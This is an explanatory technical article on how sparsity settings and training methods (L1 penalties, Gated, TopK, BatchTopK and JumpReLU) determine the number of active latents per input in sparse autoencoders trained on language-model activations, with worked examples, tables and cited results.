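# How sparsity settings determine the number of features active per input in sparse autoencoders

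## What are the features, or latents, of a sparse autoencoder, and how are the active ones counted?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, so that the list of active entries describes in readable terms what the larger network has computed at that point. The length of the list depends on the input and on settings chosen by the person training the SAE.

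A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. The vector's length, d, depends on the model. It is 768 in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much SAE research. In some parts of a network, each number is the output of a single unit, or neuron, and the obvious way to interpret the vector is to look for what makes each neuron fire.

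Interpreting neurons one at a time usually works poorly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in a vision model that fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

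The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a concept or property that the network represents. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. Only 768 directions in a 768-dimensional space can be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active feature makes the others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If features are rare, interference is low because few of them are active together.

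In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in a network small enough to inspect completely. They trained it to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored extra features in overlapping directions when each feature was usually absent. A purely linear network never did this, because it lacks a nonlinear output step that can filter out small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this carries over to real networks.

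Superposition may not be the only reason neurons respond to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron fires at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to redesign the language model and instead decomposed its activations after training.

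### The equations

An SAE works in two steps. The encoder computes n numbers from the activation vector x, and the decoder uses these numbers as weights on n directions, whose sum x̂ approximates the original:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is the encoder's weight matrix, with n rows and d columns. D is the decoder's, with d rows and n columns, and b and c are learned offsets. The function σ sets many of the results to zero. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each of the n positions in z is one latent. Written out, the decoder's sum is

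x ≈ b + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + zₙDₙ

where Dᵢ, column i of D, is the direction that belongs to latent i. A latent whose value is zero drops out of the sum, and the latents that remain are the active ones.

Every latent therefore has two sets of weights, a row of E that determines when it fires and a column of D that determines what it contributes. The two can point in different directions. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of 0.5 between them, where 1 means the same direction.

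Training adjusts all these weights, over 8 billion activation vectors in the case of Bricken and colleagues, to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original vector and the SAE's output. The term ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' values, and the coefficient λ sets its weight. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ReLU alone would not be enough to make z sparse, because it lets small positive values through, and a vector with many small values is still dense. Other designs drop the ‖z‖₁ penalty and enforce sparsity through σ itself.

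Sparse autoencoders are restricted to few active latents because good reconstruction alone doesn't show which combination of latents the network was using. With input dimension d = 768 and n = 12,288 latents, the decoder's sum gives 768 equations in 12,288 unknowns, so infinitely many combinations fit any given vector exactly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) notes that reconstruction becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches d. Requiring few active latents rules out most of these combinations. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, uses the same idea to recover long vectors from fewer measurements than they have entries, provided the vectors are mostly zeros.

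The requirement also fits the belief that any one token involves only a few of the concepts a language model represents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and a few more. But sparsity does not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input would explain nothing, even though it could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate latent for every possible vector.

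### Latents and features

A latent is a unit of the SAE. A feature is a concept that the studied network represents, and a latent may or may not capture one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make this distinction, but many older papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both.

A latent may not match a concept exactly, even when it was chosen for being easy to analyse, as one studied by Bricken and colleagues was. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their training data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, which is strong evidence that the latent is related to Arabic. However, it misses some Arabic text. On five occurrences of the prefix "al-", it did not fire and a different latent did. A count of the active latents on an Arabic sentence therefore includes several that each cover part of the same concept.

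A readable latent is also weaker evidence about the network than it looks. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the language model's weights at random and trained an SAE on the result, they still got many latents that each fired on one particular token. The shuffled model's latents even had a higher median score than the real model's on an automated test of interpretability. Two other results support the real model's latents. Switching off the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, so the model does use that direction. A typical latent also had a close counterpart in an SAE trained on a second copy of the language model with a different random start. The median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the best-matching neurons.

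### L0, dictionary size and density

The number of latents active on one input is called the L0, after the mathematical notation for the number of nonzero entries in a vector. Papers usually report its average over many tokens. The total number of latents, n, is called the dictionary size or width. The expansion factor is n divided by d, the length of the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues used activation vectors of length 512 and trained SAEs with expansion factors from 1 (512 latents) to 256 (131,072 latents).

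These quantities describe the whole SAE, whereas activation density is the share of tokens on which a single latent has a nonzero value. Both L0 and density count a faint activation the same as a strong one, which loses information. When the Arabic latent is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its value is above 5.

An exact identity ties density to L0. Take N tokens, and let aᵢₜ be 1 if latent i is active on token t and 0 if it is not. Adding up aᵢₜ over all latents gives the L0 of token t. Adding it up over all tokens and dividing by N gives pᵢ, the density of latent i. The order of the additions makes no difference, so

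average L0 = (1/N) Σₜ Σᵢ aᵢₜ = Σᵢ (1/N) Σₜ aᵢₜ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The densities of all the latents sum to the average L0, so the mean density is the average L0 divided by n, the number of latents. This is true for any data and any SAE, even if the latents do not fire independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a synthetic data set with five features, each present 40% of the time, and made one of them tend to appear with the others. The average number present is still 5 × 0.4 = 2. The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does the same on a larger scale, with roughly 16,000 synthetic features and an average of 34 present per sample, a mean rate of about 0.2%.

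For a real case, take GPT-2 Small with d = 768 and an expansion factor of 16. The dictionary then has 12,288 latents. If 32 are active on an average token, the mean density is 32/12,288, or 0.26%, which means that a latent of average density fires once every 384 tokens. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes an SAE with exactly these settings, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) still uses GPT-2 Small at expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16, with L0 targets of 32, 64 and 128. The mean densities for the full grid in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* follow from the identity:

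| Dictionary size | Expansion factor | L0 = 16 | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4 | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.08% |
| 6,144 | 8 | 0.26% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| 12,288 | 16 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 0.52% |
| 24,576 | 32 | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.26% |

Doubling the dictionary size at a fixed L0 halves the mean density. The SAEs in *Llama Scope* (2024), built for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, all have 50 active latents per token, and the latents in the wider ones fire less often.

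The density of a particular latent can be far from the mean. Suppose that 20 of the 12,288 latents each have a density of 0.5. They account for 10 of the 32 active latents on an average token, although they make up less than 0.2% of the dictionary. The other 12,268 latents account for the remaining 22, so their mean density is only 0.18%. This SAE has an L0 of 32, but only about 22 of the active latents on a typical token do much to distinguish it from other tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than a tenth of all tokens. Because the densities of all the latents add up to L0, an SAE with an L0 of 32 can have no more than 320 dense latents.

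Densities vary widely between latents, and those in Bricken and colleagues typically lie between one in a thousand and one in a million. Averaging over tokens can hide as much variation as averaging over latents. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, but he found one input on which 95% of these rare latents fired at once. They can therefore add many active latents to the count for a single input, even though their low densities make them seem negligible.

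### Tokens, prompts and datasets

L0 counts the latents active on a single token. People who paste a paragraph into an SAE viewer often want to know which latents are active anywhere in it, and that number is much larger. The GPT-2 Small SAE from above has exactly 32 latents active on every token, so a 128-token passage produces 4,096 activations. These could come from as few as 32 different latents, if the same ones fire on every token, or as many as 4,096, if none repeats. If every latent had the mean density of 0.26% and fired independently on each token, its chance of appearing somewhere in the passage would be 1 − (1 − 0.0026)¹²⁸, or about 28%, and the passage would activate about 3,500 different latents. Actual text should activate fewer, because densities are uneven and because a latent for a language or a topic tends to fire repeatedly in the same passage.

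Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, count active latents both per token and per sentence. Their SAE has 4,096 latents, with 32 active on each token of generated speech. To find latents related to an emotion, they count a latent as active for a whole sentence if it fires on any token in it, and define its activation rate as the share of sentences in which it is active. They reason that an emotion usually lasts for the whole utterance and that single tokens are noisy. The sum of these rates over all latents is the average number of different latents active per sentence, which is not the L0 and grows with sentence length. Du and colleagues compare emotional and neutral renderings of the same text in the same voice, so this inflation affects both sides of their comparison. A sentence-level rate would be misleadingly high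 if compared with a density measured on tokens.

The largest of the counts is the number of latents that fire at least once on an entire dataset. It measures how much of the dictionary is in use but gives almost no information about L0. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive and the rest "dead". This count depends heavily on how much text the researchers ran. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without activity, whereas *Llama Scope* counts a latent as inactive after 100,000. A latent that fires at random on one token in a million has a 90% chance of staying silent for 100,000 tokens, but would fire about ten times over 10 million. The 7% of dead latents that Gao and colleagues report for their largest SAE therefore can't be compared directly with the roughly 10% of inactive ones that *Llama Scope* considers satisfactory.

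## How does the training method set the number of active latents?

Some training methods let the practitioner set L0 directly, while others require setting something else and measuring L0 after training. All the methods start from n pre-activations, E(x − b) + c, which are the encoder's results before the function σ sets any of them to zero. The pre-activation of latent i is written hᵢ. The methods differ in which pre-activations σ sets to zero and in what the training loss penalises.

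### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Bricken and colleagues keep L0 low by adding an L1 penalty, λ‖z‖₁, to their loss, where the practitioner chooses λ. A larger λ gives a lower L0, but no formula converts one into the other, and *SynthSAEBench* describes the relation as nonlinear and different from model to model. To get an L0 of 32, practitioners usually have to train several SAEs with different values of λ and keep the one that comes closest.

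Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct. But that number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, meaning no slope that tells the training procedure which way to move the weights. The L1 norm does have one. A single latent is enough to show how it produces zeros. Suppose that the latent's decoder direction has length 1 and that the input lies along this direction, at distance a from the offset b. If the latent takes the value z, the loss is

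(a − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, or at z = 0 if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty turns the latent off when its contribution would be small, as intended, but it also subtracts λ/2 from the latent's value whenever it stays on. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of λ = 1 and a = 1, where the SAE outputs ½ although it could have reconstructed the input perfectly. This underestimation, called shrinkage, grows with λ, so lowering L0 by raising λ also makes the values of the remaining latents less accurate.

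Training can also lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents. Halving the encoder's weights and offsets and doubling the decoder's weights halves ‖z‖₁ but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. Practitioners usually prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder column at 1.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the best values were higher on average than the encoder's values. In SAEs trained with TopK, which has no such penalty, the corrections were smaller and were increases about as often as decreases. Correcting the values closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between the two kinds of SAE, so shrinkage can't be the only problem with L1.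 The penalty may also cause the SAE to learn worse directions or choose worse latents to activate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found that rescaling the shrunken values after training was not enough.

### Gated SAEs

The encoder of an ordinary SAE has two jobs, detecting which latents are active and estimating how strongly. Only detection needs a sparsity penalty. The Gated SAE that Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed therefore computes two pre-activations for each latent, gᵢ for detection and mᵢ for magnitude:

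zᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of g, so it does not pull the magnitudes down. However, the on-off decision is a step, and no gradient passes through it to the weights behind g. The loss therefore has a third term, which asks the positive part of g to reconstruct the input by itself through a frozen copy of the decoder:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂(ReLU(g))‖²

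The extra term increases the computation for each training step by 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. The Gated SAEs still needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. The practitioner must still tune λ and can only measure the resulting L0 after training.

To save parameters, gᵢ and mᵢ use the same encoder direction and differ only in scale and offset. If w is the encoder's response along that direction, gᵢ = w + p and mᵢ = sw + q, where s is positive. Then gᵢ is above zero exactly when mᵢ is above q − sp. A Gated SAE with shared directions is therefore equivalent to an SAE that computes only m and sets each latent to zero unless mᵢ exceeds that latent's own fixed threshold. JumpReLU SAEs, covered below, use the same kind of threshold but train it differently.

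### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK removes the penalty altogether. It keeps the k largest pre-activations of each input, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone:

z = TopK(E(x − b)), loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

In a TopK sparse autoencoder, the practitioner sets k, and the autoencoder keeps the k largest latent values for each input, so k latents are active. The code of Gao and colleagues also applies a ReLU, which sets any negative values among those k to zero and could leave fewer than k active, but they report that the k largest values are almost always positive for reasonable values of k.

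Gao and colleagues list as a limitation of their method that it forces every token to use k latents. They write that this is probably suboptimal and that it would be better to constrain only the average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* does this by applying the limit to each training batch as a whole. For a batch of B inputs, BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest pre-activations, regardless of which inputs they come from. With the paper's batch size of 4,096 and k = 32, it keeps 131,072. One token can have 10 active latents and another 60, but the average over the batch is 32.

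Because k is an average, it doesn't have to be a whole number. Only B × k does, so k = 2.5 with a batch of 4,096 simply means 10,240 survivors. TopK can't do this, because no single input can have two and a half active latents. (Other methods choose a separate k for each input.)

Researchers can set k directly, but they still have to choose its value. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on a model that reconstructs the directions of neutrinos from light detected in Antarctic ice. They tried k = 8, 16 and 32. At 8, reconstruction was worse and the SAE used less of its dictionary. Raising k from 16 to 32 made the latents fire more often but improved reconstruction only a little. They chose 16. Choosing k this way still requires training several SAEs, but the L0 of each is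 known in advance.

### JumpReLU

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a threshold θᵢ and learn it during training:

zᵢ = hᵢ if hᵢ > θᵢ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The penalty now counts active latents instead of summing their values. To see why the threshold helps, suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 3 when its feature is present and between −0.5 and 0.5 when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the small positive values through, so the latent often fires without its feature. Lowering the encoder's offset by 0.5 would prevent this but would also reduce the 3 to 2.5. A threshold of 0.5 prevents the false activations and leaves the 3 unchanged.

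The difficulty is training the threshold. On any particular batch, moving θᵢ by a tiny amount usually changes nothing, because no pre-activation lies in the sliver that the threshold crosses. The gradient is therefore zero. The average loss over all possible inputs does change smoothly, though. Raising θᵢ slightly turns latent i off on the few inputs where hᵢ was just above the threshold. Each of these inputs now has one active latent fewer, which lowers the loss by λ, but its reconstruction error usually rises. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of the average loss with respect to θᵢ:

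slope = (Rᵢ − λ) · qᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the average rise in reconstruction error from dropping the latent at the threshold, and qᵢ measures the density of hᵢ values there. When Rᵢ is greater than λ, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold; when Rᵢ is smaller, training raises it. The threshold settles where Rᵢ = λ, so a latent at its threshold reduces the error by λ on average. In the one-latent example from the L1 section, dropping the latent raises the error from 0 to a², so the threshold settles at √λ, and a latent above it keeps its full value of a.

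To estimate this slope from a batch, Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a pseudo-derivative, a made-up slope that replaces the true one only when the gradient is computed, so the SAE's output still uses the sharp step. For the step from off to on, the pseudo-derivative is −1/ε if hᵢ lies within a narrow window of width ε around θᵢ, and zero elsewhere. For the latent's value, which jumps from 0 to θᵢ, it is −θᵢ/ε in the same window.

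In effect, the method counts how many inputs are near the threshold. Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens and ε = 0.001, the values in *Jumping Ahead*, and 8 of the tokens have hᵢ inside the window. The estimate of qᵢ is then 8/(4,096 × 0.001), or about 1.95, so raising the threshold by 0.0001 should lower the latent's density by about 0.0002, or 0.8 tokens per batch. If the window's width ε, called the bandwidth, is too small, hardly any tokens fall inside the window and the estimate is noisy, while too large a bandwidth includes tokens that a small change in the threshold would not affect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 worked well across layers and models, provided the activation vectors were first scaled to an average squared length of 1.

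The L0 penalty acts only on the thresholds, and the other weights train purely for reconstruction. As with L1, the practitioner sets λ, and the resulting L0 depends on training, so it is hard to predict. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* trained JumpReLU SAEs for comparison, aiming for L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. This took λ = 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Quadrupling L0 therefore required a fivefold reduction of λ on one model and a twentyfold reduction on the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that in synthetic data, L0 can also stay close to the number of features actually present over a range of coefficients.

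The thresholds don't reliably indicate L0 either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that BatchTopK's threshold, the cutoff between the activations it keeps and those it sets to zero, was lower in SAEs with more active latents, as expected. With JumpReLU, however, the thresholds rose as L0 increased. The encoder's offsets rose too, and the researchers suspect that the higher thresholds partly compensate for this.

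JumpReLU is still used for large releases. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it as the main method for SAEs on the Qwen3 language models, citing earlier evidence that it slightly outperforms Gated and TopK SAEs.

### Aiming at a stated L0

A penalty can also aim at a particular L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace λ‖z‖₀ with a squared distance from a target T:

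λ(‖z‖₀/T − 1)²

The same pseudo-derivatives work here. On Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way had an L0 close to their target and reconstructed about as well as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0.

This formula applies to each input separately, so the loss pushes all inputs towards the same number of active latents, somewhat like TopK. For example, if T is 50 and two inputs have 10 and 90 active latents, each incurs a penalty of 0.64λ even though their average equals T. Averaging the count over many inputs before comparing it with T avoids this, and the penalty for these two inputs is then zero.

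Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) use the averaged form in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. They take an existing SAE, replace its activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, and continue training while holding L0 at its original value. Since an exact count has no gradient, they use a smooth approximation. For SAEs that started from JumpReLU or TopK, an early version of the approximation gave 190 to 209 when the true count was 160, which made the SAEs too sparse. In another run, almost every latent was active on strongly negative pre-activations while the smooth count still matched the target. Yin and colleagues changed how they counted and added a penalty against this failure. They also measured the exact L0 after training. If it was more than 1% off, they adjusted the target and trained again, up to three times.

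Random noise in training can also make an SAE miss its target L0. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports results for JumpReLU SAEs trained with a target L0 of 256 and noise added to the pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below the thresholds faster than the loss could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% too high. TopK and BatchTopK held their L0 throughout because they directly set how many latents stay active.

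*SynthSAEBench* adjusts the loss's coefficient, λ, during training without changing the loss function itself. A controller compares the current batch's L0 with the target and multiplies λ by a factor that it keeps updating. As L0 approaches the target, the controller makes smaller corrections to avoid overshooting. This works for both L1 penalties and JumpReLU.

### A small example

The table gives made-up pre-activations for four inputs, A to D, in an SAE with six latents. The last row gives a threshold for each latent.

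| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Threshold | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With k = 2, TopK keeps the two largest numbers in each row. BatchTopK keeps the 4 × 2 = 8 largest numbers in the whole table, the smallest of which is the 1.9 on input D. The fixed thresholds, as in a trained JumpReLU SAE, keep every number that exceeds the threshold in its column. The surviving latents are:

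| Input | TopK | BatchTopK | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6 (two active) | 1 (one active) | 1 (one active) |
| B | 2, 3 (two active) | 2, 3 (two active) | 2, 5 (two active) |
| C | 1, 4 (two active) | 1, 3, 4, 5 (four active) | 1, 3, 4, 5 (four active) |
| D | 2, 6 (two active) | 2 (one active) | 2, 6 (two active) |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

TopK keeps a 0.6 on input A, where one latent accounts for nearly all the activation, and discards a 2.6 on input C. BatchTopK keeps the 2.6 instead of the 0.6. The fixed thresholds produce an average of 2.25 active latents per input because they don't constrain the average to be 2. They also differ between latents, so on input B they keep latent 5 at 1.1 but discard latent 3 at 2.4.

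### Why the count in use can differ from the count in training

Under BatchTopK, the latents that fire on an input depend on the rest of the batch. In the example, C has four active latents. In a batch of four copies of C, there would still be only eight places, so each copy would keep just two latents, 1 and 4. This dependence would be awkward for anyone studying a single text, so practitioners switch to a different rule after training. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* averages the smallest value kept in each of a number of batches and uses the result as a single threshold θ for all latents. A latent is then active whenever its pre-activation exceeds θ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describe the same switch.

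The threshold no longer guarantees an average of k. Suppose θ is 1.8 in the example. The same eight pre-activations survive, so the average is still 2. But on text made up entirely of inputs like C, four latents exceed the threshold every time, so the L0 is 4, twice the k used in training. On text made up entirely of inputs like A, it is 1. An SAE trained on general web text with k = 32 can therefore have a different L0 on computer code or chat transcripts. Users who need the actual L0 have to measure it on their own text. JumpReLU thresholds have the same property, except that they are fixed from the end of training and come with no guarantee of a particular k.

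A small error in θ also matters for inputs near the cutoff. If θ were 2.0, input D would have no active latents, and the SAE would reconstruct it as the constant offset b.

To study which latents fire together, *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses a separate threshold for each latent, because under BatchTopK the latents that fire on a given token depend on the rest of the batch. It uses 5 million tokens to search for the threshold at which each latent fires as often as it did under BatchTopK. This keeps each latent's density close to its value in training, at least on similar text.

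TopK SAEs can also use a fixed threshold in place of the top-k rule. The public TopK SAEs that Yin and colleagues used come with a stored threshold, the average over tokens of the k-th largest pre-activation. In the small example, the second-largest pre-activations are 0.6, 2.4, 2.8 and 1.5, which average 1.825. Eight pre-activations exceed this threshold, so the average L0 is still 2, but input C now has four active latents, and A and D have one each. The same TopK SAE can therefore have different numbers of active latents on the same token, depending on whether it uses the threshold.

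Users can also change L0 on purpose after training. Gao and colleagues ran SAEs with a different k from the one used in training. Reconstruction improved steadily as k rose to slightly above the training value, then got much worse, which they interpret as overfitting to k. Replacing TopK with a threshold made reconstruction worse above the training L0 but made no difference below it. Adding a second loss term during training, computed with 4 × k active latents and weighted by ⅛, fixed both problems but made reconstruction slightly worse at k itself.

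*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains one SAE for many values of k up to 128. At every L0 up to 128, this SAE matched or outperformed TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained with k set to 32, 64 or 128. However, BatchTopK SAEs kept improving as the number of active latents rose from 128 to 512. The paper attributes this to the number of active latents varying between inputs during BatchTopK training.

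### Reconstruction at equal L0

Having more active latents nearly always lowers reconstruction error, so a fair comparison between methods requires the same L0. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that, with 32,768 latents, TopK had lower error than L1-trained ReLU SAEs at the same L0 and about the same error as Gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. Rajamanoharan and colleagues then reported that, on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK and consistently beat Gated SAEs. In both papers, the new method matched or beat the best alternative, but the researchers who proposed it had also tuned it.

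Yin and colleagues provide more neutral numbers. They evaluated ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs that others had trained and released, and their own method is a fourth one, so they have little stake in how these three rank. The table gives their results for SAEs with 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 80 on two models, Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. The last column is the rise in the language model's next-token loss when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. The error units differ between the two models.

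| Model | Method | L0 | Reconstruction error | Rise in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | ReLU with L1 | 79 | 3.04 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160m | JumpReLU | 75 | 1.98 | 0.221 |
| Pythia-160m | TopK | 80 | 1.91 | 0.222 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU with L1 | 85 | 2.55 | 0.469 |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 84 | 2.00 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 2 2B | TopK | 80 | 2.07 | 0.219 |

The L1-trained SAEs perform worst, with an error 59% higher than TopK's on Pythia-160m and 23% higher on Gemma 2 2B, despite having five more active latents on Gemma 2 2B. The differences between JumpReLU and TopK are small, and they are partly explained by the better one having a few more active latents on each model. On Pythia-160m, interpolating on a logarithmic scale between the JumpReLU SAEs with 75 and 155 active latents gives an error of 1.91 at an L0 of 80, the same as TopK's. On Gemma 2 2B, a similar correction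 leaves JumpReLU ahead by less than 2%. With 65,536 latents on that model, TopK has an error of 1.416 with 80 active latents, and JumpReLU has an error of 1.418 with 86.

Another experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests why L1 does so badly. They started from an L1-trained SAE on Pythia-160m with an L0 of 122 and an error of 2.60. When they replaced the L1 penalty with their L0 target and trained further, keeping the ReLU, the error fell only to 2.54. When they also let the activation function change shape, the error fell to 1.69 at almost the same L0. The function had developed a steep rise just above zero, much like the jump in JumpReLU. At L0 values of about 40 and 80, the same procedure closed about 80% of the gap to TopK. Most of L1's disadvantage therefore seems to arise because ReLU cannot exclude weak pre-activations without also reducing strong ones.

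BatchTopK was not part of that comparison. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, it had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64, on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 2 2B, however, it beat JumpReLU on next-token loss only at an L0 of 16. Which of these two methods does better therefore depends on both the measure and the L0, and the results come from SAEs that the researchers trained themselves. They put more weight on BatchTopK's practical advantage of reaching a chosen average L0 in a single training run.

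## What changes when the dictionary gets larger?

Under TopK, a larger dictionary lowers the mean density and leaves L0 at k. Under a fixed penalty coefficient, L0 can move as well.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, varying only the dictionary size. Each SAE had the same sparsity coefficient and was trained on 300 million tokens.

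| Dictionary size | L0 | Mean density | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 4.58% | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.57% | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.38% | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 0.71% | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 0.36% | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 0.17% | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 0.09% | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 0.04% | 1.14 |

L0 rises by about a quarter between 768 and 6,144 latents, then stays between 42.4 and 43.9 while the dictionary grows another sixteenfold. Over the whole range, mean density falls about a hundredfold, almost as much as it would under TopK. These results come from one family of SAEs on one small model, so L0 may not always level off, and the wider SAEs may have needed more training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE on GPT-2 Small needs to converge grows roughly as n^0.6. By that rule, the widest SAE in the table needs about 18 times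 as many tokens as the narrowest.

When SAEs are trained with a sparsity penalty, comparing widths at the same L0 requires retuning λ at each width. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) did this for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with seven dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 1,048,576 and several sparsity levels at each. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) instead kept λ fixed for three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and reports only that each had fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. Averaged over all its latents, the widest SAE therefore had each latent firing less than once in 110,000 tokens. Most of those latents were dead, so the live ones must have fired about three times as often as that average.

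### A scaling law for width and sparsity

Wider dictionaries reconstruct better, and Gao and colleagues measured by how much. They trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 to convergence and fitted a single formula to the error:

L(n, k) = exp(α + βₖ ln k + βₙ ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, βₖ = 0.26, βₙ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. L is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless.

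The first exponential is the part of the error that a wider dictionary can reduce, and α sets its overall scale. For a fixed k, it is a power law in n with the exponent βₙ + γ ln k. Doubling the dictionary removes about 11% of this part at k = 32, where the exponent is −0.163, and about 14% at k = 128, where it is −0.221. Nearly all of the exponent comes from the γ term, since βₙ is close to zero. Because γ is negative, adding latents removes a larger fraction of this part when more of them can be active at once. The positive βₖ would by itself make this part grow with k, but the γ term outweighs it in any dictionary with more than about 490 latents.

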